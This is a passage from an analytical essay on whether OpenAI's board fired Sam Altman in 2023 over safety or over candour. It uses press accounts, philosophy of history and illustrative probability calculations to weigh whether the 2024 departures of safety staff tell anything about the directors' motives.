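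Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer, separated the firing from the departures most carefully. For the firing, he relied on reporting that Altman had misled the board, most notably by leaving one director with the false belief that McCauley wanted Toner removed. He also mentioned that Sutskever had reportedly listed twenty occasions when Sutskever thought Altman had misled executives. Hashim described the departures as coming "in the wake of" the failed ouster and as a hollowing out of the company's supposed safety culture. He compared them with the 2021 exodus that led to Anthropic. The comparison complicates any account in which the trouble began with the firing, because people worried about safety had been leaving OpenAI two years earlier.

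Goldman focused more on OpenAI's growth. Hundreds of people from product, sales and marketing backgrounds had joined since ChatGPT, while many earlier employees came from research or safety. She said that Altman's direct involvement in the exits was unclear, but that it was "difficult to imagine" the tone he set was unconnected. Like the board, she attributed the firing itself to his lack of candour. She also reported the resignation of Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced it on the day Salib's essay came out and warned that tech companies can disempower their critics by sowing division among them.

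The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigns for binding regulation, cited the departures against the cynical view that companies talk up AI risk to win rules that shut out competitors. If that were so, the group asked, why was "the senior half" of OpenAI's safety team giving up large salaries and risking its equity? This is a fair point about Leike and a stronger one about Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But the group also counts Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whose departures are not evidence of sincerity because OpenAI dismissed them. The group shares Salib's premise about costly exits but does not apply it to Altman's firing in November 2023.

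Casey Newton changed his account more visibly than any other commentator. In November 2023 he wrote in Platformer about tensions over the pace of development and Altman's many commitments, but he was as confused as ever about why the board had fired Altman. By June 2024 he was surer, writing that ChatGPT had turned a research laboratory into something close to an ordinary venture-backed startup, and that this change was "at the heart of the tensions" that led the board to fire Altman "for reasons related to governance". He thought the staff had faced a choice during the five days in November between slow, cautious development and the new commercial company, and that most had chosen the company.

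Newton's sentence treats the commercial turn as background and governance as the main issue, so he is making perhaps half of the motive claim. He cited nothing that had emerged since November about what the directors were thinking. His article also contains an argument against his claim. He describes a cycle he had watched at Meta and Google, in which companies hire idealists to build safeguards, executives lose interest, funding dries up, some of the idealists protest, and the company dissolves their team in a reorganisation. This happened at both companies without a failed boardroom coup. If the same cycle explains the end of the Superalignment team, the team would have been dissolved whatever the board's quarrel with Altman was about.

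Outside the boardroom, then, only Salib came near to saying that safety had moved the directors, and only Newton came near to him.

| Writer | Was the worry about OpenAI justified? | Did safety move the directors? | Did the failed firing drive people out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib | Yes | Strongly implied | Not argued; both are signs of one shift |
| Samuel | Yes, especially about trusting Altman | Her theme is trust | Suggested by her starting date |
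| Transformer | Yes | No; Altman had misled the board | Suggested by the timing |
| Goldman | Partly | No; repeats the board's stated reason | Thinks Altman's influence likely |
| Center for AI Policy | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Platformer | Leaves it to the reader | In part, behind governance | Broadly yes; Altman's return settled the company's direction |

### The exchange in The Economist

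Toner and McCauley (2024), who did know what at least some of the directors had been thinking, published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* four days after Salib's essay. They argued that governments should regulate AI because no company can be relied on to regulate itself under pressure to make a profit. They wrote that if any company could have managed it, it would have been OpenAI, whose nonprofit board existed to protect the mission, but "unfortunately it didn't work."

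Business Insider reported that two former directors stood by the decision to remove Altman. They said long-standing patterns in his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. Safety therefore appears in their reasons as one of the things the board could not supervise properly. This is still the view that Altman was fired over candour, with a reminder of why candour mattered at OpenAI in particular. The two also claimed vindication on safety more broadly, saying the experiment in self-governance had failed. Because their warning about AI came in the same month that the safety team fell apart, readers could easily have taken a stronger message from it than the one they wrote.

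Toner was more explicit two days later in an interview on The TED AI Show, which Hetzner reported. She rejected the speculation that a technological advance had frightened the board. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. By the end, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

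A paper about safety did play a part. In October 2023 Toner co-published one that described Anthropic's approach more favorably than OpenAI's. She said that this enraged Altman and that he began lying to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already talking seriously about whether to fire him. Her complaint was about the lying, though one could call the episode a dispute over safety because of the paper's subject.

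Hetzner thought that her remarks might be dismissed as sour grapes if they stood alone, but that they came with "similarly damaging accusations" from Leike and from the actress Scarlett Johansson, who suspected OpenAI of imitating her voice after she had refused to lend it. The company disputed this. Hetzner is unusual in using the departures to support the *candour* reading. The argument doesn't quite work, because Leike had accused the leadership of neglecting safety and had not accused anyone of lying. His thread makes it more credible that OpenAI had serious internal problems, which is a separate question from whether Altman deceived his directors.

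Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who had taken over after the firing, replied in The Economist on 30 May. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they rejected the idea that concerns about AI safety had necessitated Altman's removal, and cited the WilmerHale review. But WilmerHale had attributed the firing to a loss of trust, and the former directors' main charge was that Altman had deceived and evaded the board. The review's finding therefore weakens the safety explanation but leaves Toner's account largely intact.

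Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) gives more of the board members' reply. They had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during their six months on the board. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had been a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months. That is a decent reason for not having thought the launch worth mentioning to the board, but it does not contradict the claim that the board was uninformed. Their praise of Altman is weaker evidence, because a chief executive whose last board fired him for lack of candour has strong reason to be candid with the next one. His behaviour in 2024 therefore reveals little about 2023. Salib's reasoning has the same problem, though it points the other way, because he also drew conclusions about November 2023 from later events.

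Taylor and Summers had some points in their favor, since the law firm's review supported them and the two former directors had lost a fight and had reputations to defend. But Hashim noted a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. The Decoder summarized the former directors' view as being that Altman had the wrong personality to lead a company whose work could have such an impact. That seems a fair summary, and it describes an argument about Altman's character, which mattered so much because of AI.

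### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has held most firmly to the candour reading, although he takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone. Soon after the firing, he decided that Altman had earned it through ordinary misconduct, the worst of which was lying to one director about what another had said in order to get Toner off the board. In 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a detailed reconstruction of the affair, and Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that it had confirmed his view. He called the safety explanation "a false narrative" spread by Altman's allies and people who disliked anyone worried about AI. He thought safety was involved only as Altman's motive for trying to remove directors.

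Yet he sees the departures as closely connected to the firing. In his account, Altman won, consolidated his power and carried out an "ideological purge", in which most of the company's strongest alignment researchers left. So one can believe that the firing led to the departures and still deny that the firing was about safety. Anyone who thinks the departures count against the candour reading has to explain why that position is wrong.

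Some of the misconduct on Mowshowitz's list concerns safety. Altman allegedly told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. If a director votes to fire a chief executive for misreporting a safety review, it is not obvious whether to call the reason candour or safety. But the list also includes matters unrelated to dangerous AI, such as Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts at $175 million, and Murati's complaints about his management. Directors who minded all of these were probably objecting to the pattern of conduct.

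Mowshowitz has his own reason for preferring this answer, because he believes the safety story damaged people who share his fears by making them look like saboteurs. Calling the departures a "purge" also goes beyond the known facts. Most of those who left resigned, Schulman praised the leadership's investment in alignment as he left, and a shortage of computing power would drive researchers out even if nobody wanted them gone. Mowshowitz himself adds that OpenAI still has many excellent people working on alignment and has handled its releases more responsibly than several competitors, though less so than Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with Salib's view that the company had simply abandoned safety.

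Karen Hao called the firing a clash of ideological extremes in November 2023, but she later gave a more complicated picture of Sutskever. In an extract that Slashdot carried in May 2025, her sources describe a man who talked about building a bunker to protect the scientists once AGI arrived. By mid-2023, they said, he was also losing faith that OpenAI could keep up the technical progress needed to reach AGI, or could bear the responsibility of it with Altman in charge.

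Hao's account of Sutskever's worries is the closest any of these writers comes to a safety motive in somebody who voted, but it fits the safety reading awkwardly. Half of the worry is that OpenAI would go too slowly. The other half is about safety in the broadest sense, but it takes the form of distrust of Altman, so the safety and candour readings would both be true of Sutskever. Hao relied on people familiar with his thinking, not on Sutskever himself. If they were right, he had these doubts before the Superalignment team lost its fight for computing power, and the 2024 resignations are not needed to establish them.

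The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 re-examined the same events. Tech Brew's summary of it includes the failed firing and the fate of the Superalignment team in one account of how OpenAI's safeguards had eroded. Altman's allies now fill the board that once had the power to fire him, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company, and the inquiry into the firing never produced a written report. The missing report weakens Taylor and Summers's reply in The Economist, because they were citing findings that nobody outside could check. The other two points concern what happened after the directors lost, so they bear on vindication and consequence. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI ...", and said that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". A director who already suspected this in 2023 would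 have had a reason to want him out, but the remark does not show that any of them voted because of it.

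## How a later event can be evidence of an earlier motive

The resignations happened in 2024 and Altman made his remark about his "vibes" in 2026, so neither can have been a reason for what the directors did in November 2023. But later events are often evidence of earlier states of mind. For example, if a cashier suspected of theft flies to Brazil on Thursday, police can treat the flight as evidence of what she was planning on Monday.

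The 2024 departures might be connected to the directors' reasons in four ways, which are easy to confuse. The same conflict inside the company might have caused both the firing and the departures. The failure of the firing might have driven people out. Someone who left might have known why the directors voted as they did and said so. Or a writer might redescribe the firing in light of what followed, for example as the start of the fight that ended the Superalignment team. This kind of redescription sounds like a discovery about 2023, but it adds no evidence about the directors' motives.

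### Describing an event by what followed it

In 1962 the American philosopher Arthur Danto drew attention to what he called narrative sentences, which refer to "at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earlier one (quoted in Haddock, *Danto's Dialectic*). For example, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes an event in 1618, but it is true only because the fighting lasted thirty years, so nobody could have known it at the time.

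Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including, as van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative*, what goes on in people's minds. By the evening of 17 November 2023, a Chronicler at OpenAI would have had a complete record of the four directors' reasons, but no record of what the firing led to. The Chronicler could not have written "the board took the step that led OpenAI to lose its safety team", because the team still existed. According to a line of Danto's quoted in *Fixity of the Past. The Past Changes but Events Don’t*, the Chronicler could not even write that one thing "is a cause of" another.

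Haddock's own example is that Margaret Thatcher brought on Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands when she decided to withdraw the warship Endurance from the South Atlantic. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what she was trying to do. Van den Akker uses Danto's case of Frederick, the Elector Palatine, whose schemes to win the crown of Bohemia had consequences for the whole of Europe that he "never intended". Van den Akker also accepts the historian Quentin Skinner's rule that an account of what somebody meant must be wrong if that person could never be persuaded to agree with it. Toner might accept that she voted to protect the board's oversight of safety, but she could hardly accept that she was voting against the dissolution of a team that wasn't dissolved until six months later.

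Claims about motives need a different kind of verb, such as "trying to" or "seeking", which Danto called project-verbs. Haddock points out that someone can be writing a book even if they never finish it. Similarly, "the directors were trying to keep OpenAI safe" was either true or false on 17 November, and neither Altman's return nor anything that happened in 2024 could change that.

Outsiders could not see the directors' motives when the board fired Altman. *What did Danto show?* compares the length of the Thirty Years' War with the marks of a glacier. In 1618 even a perfect observer could not have found out how long the war would last, because its length was not yet settled. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, and missed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left around them. The marks were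 already there, but Darwin learned to read them only later. The directors' motives are like those marks, because later events cannot change them but may help somebody to identify them.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) that Danto conflated the question of how important an event is with the question of how well attested it is. He says there was enough evidence in 1914 to establish how Archduke Franz Ferdinand died, but none from which anyone could infer the First World War. The war made the assassination more important but not better attested. The loss of OpenAI's safety staff likewise made the firing more important, which can easily make its causes seem clearer too.

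### A common cause or a consequence

Hans Reichenbach argued in *The Direction of Time* (1956) that if two kinds of event happen together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or something earlier causes both. The departures came after the firing, so they cannot have caused it. If the two events are connected, then the firing led to the departures, an earlier condition led to both events, or both explanations are true.

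As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out, a common cause has to meet four conditions. Write F for the firing, D for the departures and C for a prior conflict inside the company, and P(F | C) for the probability of F given C. Then:

- P(F and D | C) = P(F | C) × P(D | C)
- P(F and D | not C) = P(F | not C) × P(D | not C)
- P(F | C) > P(F | not C)
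- P(D | C) > P(D | not C)

The two inequalities mean that the conflict makes each event more likely. The two equations are harder to satisfy. They mean that once you know whether there was a conflict, the firing gives you no further information about the departures. Reichenbach called this screening off. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a barometer and a storm. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm, but the storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken.

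The failed attempt to fire Altman may have helped cause the later departures. Most of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse after it. If they were right, the firing made departures more likely even in a company where the conflict already existed, so the conflict alone would not account for the link between the two events. The conflict could still have caused both, but the departures would be weaker evidence of it because the firing partly explains them.

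There could also have been more than one conflict. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* describes Harry and Johnny, strangers who usually take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and both like diner cars, so they tend to miss the same trains, and explaining this requires knowing about both the crowding and the diner car. At OpenAI, a quarrel over resources for safety and a quarrel over Altman's honesty might each have contributed to both the firing and the departures. If so, showing that the company was unhappy before November 2023 would not settle which quarrel the directors had acted on.

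Reichenbach's principle also concerns correlations between kinds of event, but OpenAI's board fired Altman only once. According to the encyclopedia, the principle does not allow anyone to conclude from one pair of events on one occasion that they had a common cause. Its example is that fish and chips and tempura both seem to descend from a dish that the Moors cooked in thirteenth-century Spain and Portugal. This is good history, but it involves no probabilities, so the principle does not apply. Likewise, the principle cannot establish a common cause from the departures and the firing alone. It helps sort the possible explanations, but the probabilities have to come from elsewhere.

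### The likelihood ratio, with invented numbers

The standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, you state it as odds and multiply by this ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it is not, so either illness alone has a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds of tainted food start at 1 to 9, rise to 8 to 9 (a probability of 0.47) if the leading lady is ill, and reach 64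 to 9 (about 0.88) if the leading man is ill as well. Multiplying by 8 twice is valid only because the two illnesses are independent given the state of the food.

The inference takes more steps in OpenAI's case, because the departures are at best evidence of a conflict, and the conflict is evidence of a motive. The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

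Suppose the boards of 1,000 companies like OpenAI have just fired their chief executives, and no staff have left yet. Let C be a conflict over safety that predates the firing, and M a safety motive among the directors. C has a probability of 0.5, so 500 of the companies had such a conflict. The directors acted on safety in 250 of those, and in the other 250 they fired the chief executive for another reason despite the conflict among staff. Among the 500 companies with no conflict, the directors acted on safety in a tenth, or 50. That makes 300 companies with a safety motive, so the probability of M before any departures is 0.30.

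Suppose that a wave of safety departures follows with probability 0.8 where there was a conflict and 0.2 where there was not. It then happens in 400 companies that had a conflict and 100 that did not. The directors had a safety motive in 200 of the 400 and 10 of the 100. So 210 of the 500 companies with a wave of departures had a board that acted on safety, and M rises from 0.30 to 0.42.

The increase is real but small, given how strong the evidence looks. Departures were four times as likely in companies with the conflict as in those without it, but only about 1.7 times as likely in companies with a safety motive (70 per cent) as in those without one (41 per cent). The evidence is weaker for the motive because many boards in conflicted companies had other reasons.

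The figure of 0.2 is also too favorable to the argument. It assumes that a company with no previous conflict over safety would seldom lose its safety staff, but the failed firing at OpenAI might have driven people out anyway. If the probability of departures without a prior conflict is 0.6 instead, they happen in 700 companies, of which 230 had a safety motive, and M rises only to 0.33. If it is 0.8, the same as with a conflict, M stays at 0.30. In that case the departures are purely a consequence of the failed firing and would have followed whatever the directors' reasons were, so they are no evidence of those reasons. How close the true figure is to 0.8 depends on how well other causes explain the departures.

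| What one assumes about the departures | Probability with a prior conflict | Probability without one | Safety motive, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly follow a conflict | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| The failed firing would have driven people out anyway | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| They never happen without a conflict | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The directors' motive itself affects them | 0.9 if the directors acted on safety, 0.3 if they did not | 0.2 | 0.59 |

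The 0.50 in the table is the highest value M can reach. If departures happened only at companies with a conflict, they would prove that there had been one, and M would equal the share of conflicted companies whose boards acted on safety, which is half. More departures, or more famous ones, could not raise M further because they could only prove the conflict.

The 0.5 ceiling assumes that, given the conflict, the motive does not affect departures, so P(D | C and M) = P(D | C and not M). Departures would then be equally likely in a company with a conflict whether the directors fired the chief executive over safety or over his expenses. If this assumption is wrong, the probability of M given departures can exceed 0.5. In the last row of the table, departures are three times as likely in conflicted companies where the directors acted on safety as in those where they did not. They occur in 225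 companies of the first kind, 75 of the second, and 100 with no conflict, 10 of which had a safety motive. The directors therefore had a safety motive in 235 of the 400 companies with departures, or 0.59.

The assumption could fail at OpenAI if staff learned why the directors had voted to fire Altman and left because that cause had lost. But even Kokotajlo, who left partly because the directors were removed, was reacting to what he believed about their outlook. He would presumably have believed the same thing if they had fired Altman only for lying.

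Conflicts also vary in severity, and more severe ones might make both a safety motive and departures more likely. Suppose half the conflicts are mild, with a 0.3 chance of a safety motive and a 0.65 chance of departures, and half are severe, with chances of 0.7 and 0.95. The averages are the same as before, and the probability of M rises only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45.

The motive might even make departures less likely, because a company whose board had just revolted over safety might take more trouble to keep its safety researchers happy. If the probability of departures were 0.6 in conflicted companies where the directors acted on safety, 0.9 in conflicted companies where they did not, and 0.2 elsewhere, the probability of M would rise only to 0.34.

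The ceiling depends on the probability that directors act on safety when there is a conflict over it. Someone who puts that probability at 0.9 begins with M at 0.50 and ends at 0.74. Salib's inference from the departures to the firing requires a high probability, which the departures cannot establish. Evidence for it has to come from what the directors did and wrote in 2023, or from what is known about them as people. A reader whom the May 2024 departures convinced of the safety reading must have already believed that these directors would act on a safety conflict, or else have been influenced partly by knowing the outcome.

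### Witnesses

Tucker argues that historians trace similar pieces of evidence back to a common cause, which may be an event. He compares them to scholars who reconstruct a lost text by tracing its similar surviving copies back to a shared ancestor on a family tree, called a stemma codicum. His account is a better guide to this case than reasoning from correlations, which most historians do not do.

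According to a largely admiring review of Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tucker thinks historians care only about causal chains that preserve information about their origins. He also distinguishes sciences that look for a type of cause from those, like history and evolutionary biology, that look for one particular cause. This partly answers the worry about Reichenbach. The firing happened only once, but that is no obstacle if the surviving evidence is detailed enough.

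Resignations are very weak evidence of the directors' motive. Leike's departure would have looked the same from outside whatever D'Angelo had been thinking on 17 November. A statement from someone who had heard the directors' reasons would be a different kind of evidence because its content would depend on those reasons, so testimony can raise M past the ceiling. Suppose a witness is four times as likely to say that the directors acted over safety if this is true as if it is false. From the same invented starting point of 0.30, one such witness raises M to 0.63. A second, equally reliable witness who learned it separately raises M to 0.87. If the second witness is repeating the first, M stays at 0.63.

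An employee's opinion about why the board fired Altman adds no independent evidence if it came from a source we already have. By the time people began to leave in 2024, newspapers had already reported all the rival explanations. An employee who thought the board had acted over safety, or over candour, might have got that view from Sutskever, from a colleague who had read The Atlantic, or from the same news reports as everybody else. Five employees who agreed might therefore be five independent witnesses, or they might all be repeating one source.

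According to the review, historians leave out sources that seem too unreliable and learn early to distrust uncorroborated claims, but they do not put figures on reliability. By that standard, the 2024 departures provide almost no testimony about the board's motive. In their public statements about leaving, none of the people who resigned or lost their jobs claimed to know why the directors fired Altman. Even Leike, who could have heard the reasons from Sutskever, did not mention the firing in his thread. Lightcap and Shear did make claims about the reasons, but neither was a safety researcher resigning in protest.

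If Sutskever explains his vote, his account is useful because he cast the vote, and it would be just as useful had he stayed at the company. Resigning can make a witness freer to talk or more bitter, and at OpenAI it could also bring an agreement not to criticise the company. These effects bear on how far to trust what the witness says, but resigning doesn't give him knowledge he lacked as an employee.

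### Four voters, one leaver

In the invented numbers, M stood for a safety motive "among the directors", which is vague. Four people voted to fire Altman, and only Sutskever is among the 2024 departures. D'Angelo did not leave, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats as a term of the November settlement, so their leaving is not evidence of why they voted to fire him.

The probability of a safety motive depends heavily on whether the term means that at least one voter had it or that all of them did. Suppose each of the four directors decides independently, with a 0.5 chance of acting on safety if the company has a conflict and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Each director then starts at 0.30, as before. The probability that at least one of them acted on safety is 0.64, and the probability that all four did is 0.03. After the departures, with the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.82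 and 0.05. So two people who accept the same numbers could reach different conclusions, one that safety was very probably a motive for the firing and the other that the board almost certainly did not fire Altman over safety.

The weaker standard has some merit. Four is the smallest majority on a board of six, so all four votes were needed. If Sutskever would not have voted to fire Altman without his fears about safety, the firing would have failed without them, even if the other three were thinking only about whether they could believe what Altman told them. His motive might therefore have been decisive, but it would still not have been the board's reason in the sense most people mean when they say the board fired Altman over safety.

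Sutskever is also the only voter to whom the ceiling need not apply, because the same conviction could have led him to vote against Altman in November and to resign in May, without a wider conflict connecting the two. But a chief scientist who tried and failed to remove the chief executive would probably leave regardless of his motive for trying. If the chance that he would resign was 0.9 given that he voted over safety, and 0.8 given that he did not, his resignation raises the probability of a safety motive from 0.30 to 0.33.

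The researchers who left to found Anthropic in 2021 had reportedly wanted Altman gone themselves, so what they did next is some evidence of what had bothered them. By contrast, most of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 had no part in the decision to fire him, and three of the four board members who made it were not OpenAI employees.

The 2024 departures can be evidence of why the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, fired Altman only if they stemmed from a conflict that the directors knew about at the time. Disputes over computing power inside the Superalignment team may have been bitter in the autumn of 2023, but they could not have influenced a director who had not heard of them. A resignation in 2024 by someone who may never have spoken to the directors is poor evidence that they knew of such a conflict.

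D'Angelo's case also shows that the reasoning must apply to people who stayed. If resigning is evidence that someone cared about safety in 2023, then staying must be evidence, however weak, that he did not. D'Angelo voted with the other three to fire Altman and has been on the board ever since. Perhaps he stayed because he thought someone from the old board should keep an eye on Altman, which would fit all three readings of the firing equally well.

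## Other explanations for the departures

The departures are evidence about November 2023 only if they were less likely to happen without an earlier dispute over safety. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 companies, departures that would have happened anyway did not raise the probability of a safety motive. So it matters how many of the real departures could have another explanation. Former staff, reporters and OpenAI have suggested six other causes. Under each one, we would expect different people to leave, at different times, and to say different things about why they left.

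| Suggested cause | Who should leave | When | What they should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors lost | People who saw the old board as a check on Altman | Soon after November 2023 | That nobody can overrule him now |
| Too little computing power | Researchers who run large experiments | Once the shortage hurts their work | That they lack resources |
| Loyalty to Sutskever | His team and his friends | After he leaves or loses influence | Something personal, or nothing |
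| Better offers | People whom rivals and investors want | When a job or money turns up | Thanks, and news of the next project |
| Alleged leaks | People whom OpenAI accuses | After an internal investigation | A denial |
| Ordinary turnover | Staff from every part of the company | At any time | What anyone says on leaving a job |

Some of these explanations overlap with safety concerns. A safety researcher who resigned because she could not get computing power was still resigning over safety. But if the shortage began after the firing, her resignation is not evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

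### The directors' defeat

Kokotajlo is the only person who left to have said publicly that the board's defeat was part of why he did. Goldman describes the loss of three directors focused on AGI safety, presumably Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Kokotajlo said of their loss, "That sort of sealed the deal. There was no turning back after that." He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" ever since.

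He had begun to think of leaving before the firing, however, and told Goldman that in retrospect he "should have just done it". He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "a betrayal" of a plan from 2022, the year he joined, to study the long-term risks of AGI, get companies to promise how they would respond to dangerous thresholds, and offer the results to legislators as a template. The firing probably hastened his departure, but he might have left somewhat later anyway for the same reasons. This is what one would expect if an older conflict lay behind both events, though it rests on his own account of his thinking, given nine months after the firing.

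The timing loosely fits this explanation. Nobody in the table of departures left before February 2024, three months after the directors lost the fight over Altman's firing. Transformer reported that concern about OpenAI's governance grew in March, when Altman regained his board seat, and Kokotajlo and O'Keefe both left in April. But Saunders had already left by March, and Leike stayed until May.

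The staff letter of November 2023 is better evidence, because people had to decide whether to sign it before anyone knew how the affair would end. By the Monday evening 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 95 per cent by Transformer's figure, so non-signers were between 3 and 5 per cent of the company. Yet Transformer reports that half of the eight safety people it listed as gone by mid-May 2024 "appear" not to have signed: Leike, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner liked a Twitter post in which Transformer's writer pointed this out.

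This somewhat favours the safety reading, because it suggests that a group of safety-minded staff was already much less willing than its colleagues to fight for Altman while the old board was still in place. Nobody has published how many of the safety staff who stayed at OpenAI also refused to sign. If most of them did, refusing was typical of safety staff and doesn't help to explain who left.

People could also have refused to sign for reasons unrelated to the directors. Signing meant threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen AGI. Someone who feared careless development might have disliked that prospect whatever they thought of the firing. Leike may have reasoned this way, since he appears not to have signed but did publicly call on the board to resign.

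Leike's call for the directors to resign is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that they were fighting for the safety staff, who left when the directors lost. He ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, so if the board had acted to protect that team's work, he would have been among the people most likely to hear of it and would have had the most reason to be grateful. He may not have known the directors' reasons, since they had told the staff almost nothing. Or he may have shared their worries but thought they had handled the firing so badly that the company would collapse. Either way, his call for them to step down makes it hard to argue that he resigned in May because they had lost.

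Sutskever's behaviour raises a similar problem. If he, the most prominent person to leave in 2024, left because the board had been defeated, he had helped to defeat it. Within three days of voting to fire Altman, he had publicly regretted the vote and signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He could have regretted what the vote did to the company and still thought he had good grounds for it. His later account of that regret, which appears below with the sworn testimony, helps to separate the two.

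### Computing power

The computing explanation closely matches Leike's thread, in which he complained about compute. It fits Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Brundage poorly because their work on governance and policy needed little processing power. Schulman said that lack of support was not why he was leaving.

Whether the compute shortage helps explain the firing depends on when it began. Most of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the confrontation over Altman. If they were right, the resignations over compute were mainly a consequence of the failed firing. One source disagreed, and only that account supports an earlier quarrel over compute that Sutskever could have had in mind when he voted.

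McGrew, who delivered the refusals, and Murati, who was involved in the decisions, were on the other side of that dispute, and both left OpenAI in September 2024. The people who left that year were evidently not all on the losing side.

In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete quoted an unnamed former senior employee who thought the problem went beyond processors. "At a certain point", this person said, Aleksander Madry was the only one in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Madry led the Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, until OpenAI moved him in July 2024. The remark fits Kahn's account that safety researchers lost their influence when Sutskever stopped coming to work. But "at a certain point" is too vague to show that they had already lost it while Sutskever was on the board.

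### Loyalty to Sutskever

If people had left out of loyalty to Sutskever, most would probably have left after him, and some would have joined his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Six of the eight on Transformer's list left before he did. Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, which suggests that they had coordinated or at least talked. But Leike then joined Anthropic, and his thread was about OpenAI's priorities.

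For the explanation that staff left out of loyalty to Sutskever, November 2023, when he stopped coming to the office, is a better starting point than his resignation in May 2024. If his colleagues had been relying on him, they lost his support in November. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the shortage of compute, because they mainly lost someone who could get them resources.

The press made more of loyalty in reporting the April dismissals, because The Information had called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* (2024) suggested that his dismissal could be evidence against Altman's claim to bear Sutskever no ill will. Loyalty would then be a reason for OpenAI to push somebody out, rather than a reason for somebody to resign. Aschenbrenner's account gives this some support, since he says a lawyer asked him what he had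 been doing during the attempt to remove Altman. Even so, it would show only that executives resented Altman's firing, whatever its cause. They could have resented Sutskever's allies just as much if he had voted to remove Altman over a lie about board seats.

Murati attracted more of the departing employees than Sutskever did, at least among senior staff. According to Obsolete, both Weng and Schulman ended up at Thinking Machines, the startup Murati launched after leaving.

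### Better offers and new companies

Schulman's path best supports this explanation. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, and about six months later moved to Murati's startup. He may have been sincere, but a researcher who changes employer twice in half a year is clearly in demand and interested in other opportunities. Sutskever announced his own company within weeks of resigning, and Weng left with friendly words and no complaint.

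Departing employees' friendly statements about OpenAI are poor evidence of why they left, because the company's exit agreements had long encouraged such statements. Better pay does not explain the departure of Kokotajlo, who believed that refusing to sign his exit agreement would cost him most of his family's wealth. Brundage resigned to work independently, and neither man had obviously found a better-paid job.

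The offer explains where Leike went better than why he left. Anthropic had existed since 2021 and was already known for its safety work, so he could presumably have moved there at any time in the previous three years. An attractive job doesn't explain why he wanted to move in May 2024, but the thread gives a reason.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Barret Zoph, a senior researcher who left OpenAI on the same day as Murati, had returned by early 2026. People who leave for a better opportunity can return when their old company offers one. So far, nobody on the list of safety departures is known to have returned, which is mild evidence that they had less ordinary reasons for leaving.

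### Dismissals over alleged leaks

The leak explanation covers only Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. OpenAI had a motive to act against leaks in early 2024, because staff had talked to reporters throughout the five days in November. Futurism points to an advertisement, online by mid-January, for an "insider risk investigator" to look for suspicious activity inside the company. OpenAI dismissed the two men about three months later.

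So a crackdown on leaks may have followed from the failed firing. It would also have affected safety staff more than, say, salespeople, because alignment researchers at different organisations routinely discuss drafts with one another. Aschenbrenner said that sending a document to outside researchers was normal practice. A company could therefore dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers without objecting to anything they had said about safety. It could also use a rule that everyone breaks to get rid of someone it disliked. The public evidence about 2024 fits both explanations.

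Izmailov had moved to research on reasoning by the time he left OpenAI, so counting him among people who left over safety, as some lists do, assumes his reason for leaving instead of establishing it.

### Ordinary turnover, and the people who founded Anthropic

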